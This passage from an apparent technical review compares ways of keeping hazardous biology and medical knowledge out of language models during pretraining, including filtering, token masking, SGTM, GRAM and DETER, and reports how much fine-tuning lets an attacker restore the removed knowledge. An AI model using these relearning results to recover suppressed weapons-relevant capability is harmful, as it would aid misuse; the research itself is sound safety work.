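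Roland and colleagues list the effect of such errors as an open question. The best evidence so far is the Wikipedia experiment, where the labels came from a real topic classifier and SGTM still removed more biology than either filter. Absorption therefore seems to work despite some systematic error. But much of the unlabelled biology was probably in articles on medicine and chemistry, written in the same encyclopedic style as the labelled articles. Hazardous text that looks unlike anything the classifier flags would be a harder test.

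Systematic errors also hurt filtering, because lowering the threshold may not help much. If a classifier scores slang-filled dual-use posts near zero, even a very strict filter will keep them while dropping many harmless documents that score higher.

### Wrong labels on single tokens

Token masking has no removable part to absorb what the classifier misses. To see how much errors matter, Rathi and Radford took the labels from their best medical classifier and flipped a random share of them, so that some medical tokens became non-medical and the reverse. They trained models of up to 521 million parameters at each level of noise. The classifier already disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens, so its accuracy a was 0.89. If r is the share of labels flipped, the overall error rate is

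error rate = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

The last term accounts for wrong labels that become right when flipped. With r = 0.1, the error rate rises from 11% to about 19%.

When the labels were good, a small increase in labelling errors made masking much less effective at removing medical knowledge. Further errors made less difference once the labels were poor. A developer with a good classifier therefore has the most to gain from improving it slightly.

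Flipped labels also increase collateral loss. Suppose the classifier flags 20% of all tokens and we flip a tenth of the labels at random. The model then wrongly trains on 2% of all tokens and wrongly ignores 8%, so the masked share rises from 20% to 26%. The forget set is usually much smaller than the retain set, so random flips affect far more harmless tokens than hazardous ones.

Random flips may overstate how much labelling errors weaken removal by masking, though, because they expose the model to obvious medical words such as "catheter", which a real classifier would almost always catch. Real errors are more likely to involve borderline words, which probably teach the model less medicine. For routing, random flips probably understate the damage.

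Rathi and Radford propose making up for a poor classifier by setting its threshold very low and training a larger model. The low threshold may hide nearly all the medical tokens while leaving a reasonable share of the harmless ones, and a large enough model can still learn what it needs from those.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a strict filter masks 99% of medical tokens and 60% of harmless ones. That leaves 40% of the harmless tokens but only 1% of the medical ones, so a harmless token is 40 times as likely to remain. With 2.5 times as much text, the model would learn from as many harmless tokens as it would with no filter, but only 2.5% as many medical tokens. Training would also take about 2.5 times as much compute, because masked tokens still take up room in each batch.

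In tests on models of up to 521 million parameters with different masking thresholds, stricter filters came closer to combining high medical loss with low non-medical loss as the models grew. But stricter filters also made the models worse at everything, and masking a larger share of tokens raised the loss on harmless text more. Training a larger model can make up for this only if the developer has the extra compute and text.

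Two things limit what this experiment shows about poor classifiers. All the thresholds came from the best classifier, so the researchers showed that a good classifier still works at a strict setting and inferred that a poor one would too. The harmless tokens that a strict medical filter masks are also likely to be concentrated in biology, so general knowledge could recover with a moderate amount of extra text while biology stayed well behind.

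More accurate classifiers made better filters. In a separate test, Rathi and Radford set the thresholds of several classifiers so that each flagged exactly 20% of tokens. Models trained with the more accurate classifiers reached high medical loss and low non-medical loss at smaller sizes. This is close to a direct test of how much precision matters, because the amount of masked text was the same for every classifier.

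A token classifier also seems to learn better from poor labels than a document classifier does. Rathi and Radford trained weak classifiers on a 13-million-parameter model and used their labels to train stronger ones on the 224-million-parameter model. The strong token classifier did better than the weak one that had labelled its training data, but the strong document classifier did worse than its weak counterpart. Giving every token in a sentence or document the same label worked nearly as well as labelling each token separately, though the gap grew with model size. A developer could therefore use token masking on a subject that lacks precise token labels.

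The timing of an error may matter too. When the researchers began masking only after 40% of training, masking was about ten times less effective than when it began at the start. A developer who discovers halfway through training that the classifier has been missing a category of text can't make up for it just by masking that category from then on.

### How removal changes with model size

Three studies tested how well removal works as models get larger:

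| Study | Parameters | Result as models grew |
|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | 61 million to 1.8 billion | Filtering set medicine back further, and token filtering did so more than document filtering |
| Roland and colleagues | 50 million to 5 billion | Removed subjects fell further behind an ordinary model, with little change on general text |
| Shilov and colleagues | 8 million to 64 million | Leakage fell |

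In models with 1.8 billion parameters, Rathi and Radford found a slowdown on medical text (the inverse of the compute ratio) of more than 7,000 times for token removal and around 30 times for document filtering. With the earlier exponent of 0.05, these slowdowns correspond to loss increases of about 56% and 19%.

The 7,000-fold figure is very uncertain. The models in this series ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and were trained on text in proportion to their size. Training compute grows with the number of parameters times the amount of text, so the smallest model used about 1/890 of the compute of the largest. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore seems to require extending the ordinary model's curve well below the smallest model. The comparison also favours token filtering because it uses loss, and neither number measures collateral loss. Still, the gap is so large that token filtering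 very likely removed more medical knowledge.

There is little evidence that larger models lose less adjacent knowledge. In Glarou and Jaggi's results, discussed earlier, the damage to biology did not fall steadily with model size under either token removal or document filtering.

Roland and colleagues trained models at seven sizes, with the dual-use text fixed at 1% of the general text. They compared GRAM, LoRA and filtering in the profile that keeps virology and removes the other three subjects. The ratio on the removed subjects fell similarly for all three methods as the models grew. General performance stayed near that of the ordinary model.

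One suggestion is that a small model mostly learns general features of language, such as grammar and common words, from a cybersecurity paper. A filtered model can learn those from other text, so it loses little. A larger model has already mastered the basics, so more of what it gains from the paper is specific to cybersecurity. A filtered model can't get that from general text, so the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens as model size increases.

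GRAM's score on virology, the subject it was supposed to keep, jumped unexpectedly at 5 billion parameters, probably because of the training settings rather than the model's size. At that size, the researchers switched to the better way of combining batches but still drew on the dual-use text three or four times as often, which they had done to offset the weakness of the simpler way. As a result, GRAM learned more virology than intended. They think that with suitable settings GRAM would have scored about the same as filtering and LoRA. They also trained only one model per method at 2 and 5 billion parameters, so the results at those sizes are less certain than the rest.

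Even if GRAM lost the equivalent of 4% of training compute on general text at every model size, the total loss would be much greater for a very large model because its training budget is much larger.

Shilov and colleagues found that leakage fell consistently as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, whatever share of the Spanish text was unlabelled. They kept the size of the removable part fixed, so it made up a smaller proportion of the larger models. They contrast this with research on data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the training text. That research found that the number of examples needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew, even though larger models were trained on far more text. If the same is true of dangerous knowledge, a filter has to become more accurate as models grow.

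But leakage is a share of the missed text, and a model with eight times as many parameters was trained on about eight times as much Spanish. At a fixed rate of missing labels, its leakage would have to fall to an eighth to keep the equivalent number of Spanish tokens the same. The largest model tested is also thousands of times smaller than the biggest commercial ones, so the trend is encouraging but not a good basis for predicting how those would behave.

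### Larger models still know more

Reports that removal improves with scale are based on comparing each altered model with an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues point out that, in absolute terms, larger altered models still do better on the removed subjects than smaller ones. Both can be true if removal slows the learning of those subjects without stopping it.

In the invented example below, the ordinary model's loss on virology falls as C^(−0.05), where C is the training compute, and the filtered model's loss falls more slowly, as C^(−0.03). The filtered model starts with a compute ratio of 0.5.

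| Training compute | Ordinary model's virology loss | Filtered model's virology loss | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3.00 | 3.11 | 0.50 |
| 10× | 2.67 | 2.90 | 0.20 |
| 100× | 2.38 | 2.71 | 0.08 |

By the last row, the filtered model predicts virology text better than the first ordinary model, which had nothing removed. This is true even though the ratio has fallen from 0.50 to 0.08, which makes removal look much more thorough. Rathi and Radford found the same general pattern for medicine, where their filtered models kept improving with compute, but more slowly than ordinary ones.

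The relative measure is right for estimating how much knowledge a method removes. The absolute level matters more for judging risk, because the help someone could get with a weapon depends on how much the model knows. A developer who wants to keep virology knowledge below a fixed level will therefore need more thorough removal as the model grows, which probably means a stricter threshold and more collateral loss. None of the three studies measured how collateral loss changes with size at a fixed absolute level of hazardous knowledge.

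Removal could also stop improving with model size and start to get worse. Rathi and Radford warn that sufficiently large models might learn dangerous skills from the few examples that a filter misses, or from a handful supplied in a prompt. They suggest testing models with more than 7 billion parameters, though even those may be too small to show the effect. Shilov and colleagues also worry about missed examples and see this as a reason to prefer routing. Their argument holds only if absorption still works both in much larger models and on text that the classifier fails to recognise.

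Labelling may become harder at the same time. Rathi and Radford labelled their data with Claude models far more capable than the ones they were training. The developer of the most capable model has no stronger model to label its data, and the hazardous passages that matter most may be ones that only an expert, or the new model itself, would recognise.

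## Can removed knowledge be brought back, by trusted users or by attackers?

If a public model loses some immunology along with dangerous virology, the developer may be able to spare vetted laboratories that loss by offering them a version with the knowledge intact. Suppose the public version loses 20% of its value on a subject and the trusted version loses 3% (both numbers are invented). If vetted users account for 60% of the subject's harmless uses, the average loss is 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 3% = 9.8%. If they account for only 10%, it is 18.3%, which is hardly better than having no trusted version. Restoring knowledge for vetted users therefore helps most with specialist knowledge that few people outside laboratories need, and much less with ordinary microbiology, which students and family doctors also use.

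If attackers can restore the hazardous knowledge with a little fine-tuning, the developer has given up harmless knowledge for almost no gain in safety. The ideal method is therefore easy for the developer to reverse and hard for everyone else.

### What a trusted user gets back

With standard SGTM, even the copy that a developer could keep for trusted users is weak in biology. Shilov and colleagues found that it had an 85% compute penalty on biology with the removable part still in place. This is probably because text labelled as biology could update only that part, which has less than 2% of the parameters.

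The looser version described earlier, with 256 hidden units reserved for biology in each block, does much better. Before ablation, its penalty was only 30% on biology and 3% on medicine, chemistry and environment, and it was slightly better than an ordinary model at general knowledge. A trusted user would therefore get back nearly all the adjacent knowledge. But removal is weaker, and the looser model's public version has almost as much biology knowledge as the strict model's trusted version.

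GRAM's trusted version is better still. The next table subtracts the SGTM penalties from 1 to get rough compute ratios. The two measures aren't strictly equivalent, and the GRAM figure with the module off is the earlier estimate.

| Method | Subject | Removable part on | Removable part off |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM, strict | Biology | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| SGTM, looser | Biology | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| GRAM | Virology | 0.985 | About 0.69 |

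With its virology module on, GRAM predicts virology papers almost as well as an ordinary model. But its public version also predicts them fairly well, so turning the module on adds less knowledge than the equivalent step does in the looser SGTM model.

A GRAM module can be partly turned on. When Roland and colleagues turned a module up gradually, performance on its subject improved steadily, up to about the level of an ordinary model. A developer could use this to give partial access, but a low setting weakens performance across the whole subject, including both vaccine design and the steps for making a virus more dangerous.

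### Turning on several subjects

A biosecurity laboratory might need knowledge of both virology and cybersecurity. GRAM handles such combinations much better than LoRA. Going from one active module to all four lowered GRAM's compute ratio on virology by about four points, compared with 17 for LoRA adapters. Roland and colleagues describe GRAM's subjects as combining cleanly, which slightly overstates the result given the four-point drop.

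It is unclear why the adapters interfere with each other. The cause can't be that they were never all trained together, because GRAM's four modules weren't either. Nor can it be a lack of general text, because the adapters were trained on that too. In a separate test with 100-million-parameter models, GRAM gave similar results whether its removable parts were small MLPs or LoRA adapters. This suggests that the order of training matters more than the shape of the added parts. GRAM trains its modules alongside the shared parameters, whereas the LoRA method adds each adapter to a finished, frozen model. But that test didn't combine subjects, so it can't establish why the adapters interfere.

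Trusted users should probably get only the modules they need, even with GRAM. This keeps unnecessary hazardous knowledge out of their version and avoids the small loss from combining modules.

### What each version costs to train

Filtering needs a separate training run for every combination of subjects the developer wants to offer. Roland and colleagues point out that matching a single GRAM model with four modules would take 16 runs.

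A third option is to train one model on general text, then fine-tune a copy for each subject. The table compares the costs for five profiles.

| Method | Training compute, in full runs | What the developer has to serve |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 5 | Five models |
| Fine-tuning a full copy for each subject | 1, shared between the base and the copies | Five models |
| LoRA | 1, shared between the base and the adapters | One model with four adapters |
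| GRAM | 1 | One model with four modules |

GRAM's four modules add about 197 million parameters to an 800-million-parameter model. This increases storage by about a quarter, far less than storing four extra models would.

Routing saves less training compute when a developer wants only a public version and a fully capable one. Filtering then takes two training runs instead of one, and fine-tuning the filtered model on the missing text might avoid most of the second run. Routing therefore saves the most when different trusted users need different subjects.

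### Putting knowledge back into a filtered model

Rathi and Radford think a developer could train a filtered model on the dual-use text that was removed fairly efficiently. They found that most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training, so the developer wouldn't have to start from scratch. They expect the same process to remain difficult for an attacker, who has less compute and may not have the text.

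The LoRA results support the first part of this, since the adapters restored the dual-use subjects about as well as GRAM's modules did. But each adapter was trained on only about 40 million tokens, and Roland and colleagues caution that low-rank adapters may lack the capacity to learn a subject from much more text. Shilov and colleagues also cite evidence that models may learn less from new material after pretraining than during it.

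Restoring knowledge of one subject can damage knowledge of others. In the protein models discussed earlier, recovering the viral knowledge hurt predictions for non-viral proteins more than filtering had. A trusted user would want to mix general text into the fine-tuning data to limit this damage.

The easiest way to restore knowledge is to supply it in the prompt or through a search tool. This works for both vaccine laboratories and attackers, and Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be as vulnerable to it as filtering is.

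Rathi and Radford suggest that a model lacking the knowledge would have to reason at length about a hazardous task, which would help defenders by giving monitoring systems more text to examine. A company that runs its own model can use such systems to block the request. Nobody can do this for a model that an attacker has downloaded, so the developer has to delete any removable modules before releasing it.

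### How much training undoes removal?

Shilov and colleagues tested relearning on Wikipedia by training each model on an even mix of biology and other articles until its biology loss matched the ordinary model's. They also tested the unlearning method RMU. The last column compares the amount of biology text needed for relearning with the roughly 137 million tokens of biology text in the original training data.

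| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens | Share of the original biology text |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million | 9% |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million | 62% |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million | 67% |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million | 67% |

The attacker quickly recovered the knowledge that RMU had removed, but had to repeat much of the original training on biology to undo the other three methods. SGTM and the strict filter did far more damage to medicine, chemistry and environment than the weak filter, yet added at most 8% to the attacker's work. The difference between 325 and 350 steps is too small to matter much, so the weak filter is the better choice for a developer who cares mainly about relearning.

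SGTM's general weakness doesn't explain why it resists relearning. Compared with undertrained filtered models with about the same general knowledge, SGTM still took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered model, and its biology loss stayed higher than the strictly filtered model's for roughly the first 100 steps.

Rathi and Radford found larger differences between ways of filtering. They fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers until each model's loss on such papers matched the unfiltered model's. RMU needed the least text, while document filtering needed 1.5 times as much, token loss masking 3 times and token removal 13 times. Masking was therefore twice as resistant to relearning as document filtering, even though a masked model can learn from the medical words as context.

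These ratios don't compare the methods at matched removal, because the token-filtered models had already lost more medical knowledge at the start. But a high starting loss doesn't guarantee resistance. RMU's model started with a much higher medical loss than any of the filtered models, and most of that disappeared almost immediately.

**GRAM and filtering resisted recovery of the removed knowledge about equally well.** On the children's stories, a short round of fine-tuning raised GRAM's compute ratio on the removed topics from 0.77 to 0.86, almost the same change as for filtering. LoRA's ratio rose from 0.69 to 0.77. With the real dual-use papers, Roland and colleagues again found that GRAM, LoRA and filtering resisted recovery much better than MaxEnt, the unlearning method they tested.

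The test used the same amount of fine-tuning text for every model size. That amount equaled about 22% of the text on each subject in the smallest model's training data, but 0.2% for the 5-billion-parameter model. So larger models recovered less partly because the attack was smaller relative to their training data. The test is fair if attackers can find only a fixed number of hazardous documents, but it doesn't show how much the larger models would recover with more.

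GRAM's auxiliary spread setting affects resistance to fine-tuning as well as collateral loss. After fine-tuning, the ratio on the removed story topics was 0.78 when forget text had never updated the shared parameters, and 0.97, or nearly full recovery, when it had always updated them.

### Training against the removed subject

DETER, the method that Glarou and Jaggi developed, tries to make relearning harder by combining document filtering with occasional training against the forget set. For medicine, it has three steps:

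1. A classifier ranks all documents by how medical they are, and the developer drops the highest-ranked ones until 20% of the tokens are gone.
2. The developer sets aside the most medical of the dropped documents, which contain 5% of all the original tokens.
3. The model trains on the filtered text as usual, but after every 50 steps it takes one suppression step on the documents set aside.

The suppression step minimises the ordinary loss with its sign reversed, which makes the medical text less likely. Ordinary training between suppression steps helps repair damage to everything else. The extra steps add about 2% to the training compute. The second set of running averages, which prevents the severe biology damage described earlier, increases the memory needed by roughly a third to a half.

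The next table gives results for models with about one billion parameters. Each loss is shown as the change from an unfiltered model's loss. The last column shows how much text from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers.

| Method | General text loss | Biology task loss | Medical task loss | PubMed tokens to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
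| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token removal | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| DETER | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

Recovering the removed knowledge took about 20 times as much text with DETER as with filtering alone. DETER's collateral loss was moderate, with a biology task loss of +0.59 compared with +0.44. It damaged biology less than token removal did but raised medical loss more. Its loss on general text was 0.03 higher than filtering's, a compute penalty of about 18% by the earlier calculation, so the effect on general knowledge isn't negligible.

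The advantage grew with model size. DETER needed 3 times as much text as filtering at 113 million parameters, 4 times at 224 million and 14 times at 521 million. The extra damage to biology fell from 0.52 in the smallest model to 0.15 in the largest, though the researchers used weaker suppression steps for the largest one.

Suppression has this effect only if it happens during pretraining. When Glarou and Jaggi used the same reversed objective on a finished 521-million-parameter model, the model needed only about 5% more text to recover than with filtering alone. At the same model size, delaying suppression until 60% of the way through pretraining increased resistance from about 14 to 16 times that of filtering, but it also raised the biology task loss from +0.70 to +1.02.

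**Suppressing single tokens.** Glarou and Jaggi also trained 113-million-parameter models against only the medical tokens in the documents set aside. Models trained against whole documents needed 3.05 times as much text to recover as models that were only filtered, while two token-level versions needed 2.43 and 2.94 times as much. They conclude that the token-level approach does less damage to biology. But for each unit of added loss on PubMed, biology loss rose by 1.04 and 1.12 units with the token-level versions and 1.11 with whole documents, so only one token-level version clearly reduced the damage relative to the medical loss. The documents set aside were already about 70% medical, so they contained little harmless text to protect. Choosing tokens might help more if a developer suppressed a broader set of documents.

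### Small budgets and an easy target

All these relearning budgets were tiny in absolute terms. The largest DETER model needed 2.09 million tokens, which is about 0.01% of its pretraining text and equivalent to perhaps a few hundred research papers. A 20-fold increase in an attacker's work adds little protection if the original amount of work was trivial.

But matching the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed may be too easy a target to count as recovery. The unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, so a model fine-tuned on PubMed could catch up partly by learning how PubMed papers are written. Scores on medical questions support this. When the filtered 521-million-parameter model matched the unfiltered one on PubMed, its medical task loss was +1.54, slightly worse than the +1.37 it had before fine-tuning.

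This might also explain why filtering looked so much weaker here than on Wikipedia, where recovery took 85 million tokens or more. Rathi and Radford used a similar PubMed test, so their ratios could have the same problem.

DETER's advantage was less clear on medical questions. When each 521-million-parameter model had caught up on PubMed, the medical task loss was +2.32 for DETER and +2.34 for token removal, though DETER had needed much more training to catch up. When Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning their two largest models well beyond that point, DETER stayed worse at medical questions than document filtering, as a resistant model should, but by the end it was no worse than token removal.

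The fine-tuning also damaged other knowledge. By the time the DETER model caught up on PubMed, its task loss had risen from +0.80 to +1.18 on biology and from +0.28 to +0.71 on general subjects. This may not discourage an attacker who cares only about medicine, but it would be a serious drawback for a hospital that wanted the knowledge back. DETER has no removable part to switch on, so a developer who wanted a good version for trusted users would probably have to train a second model.
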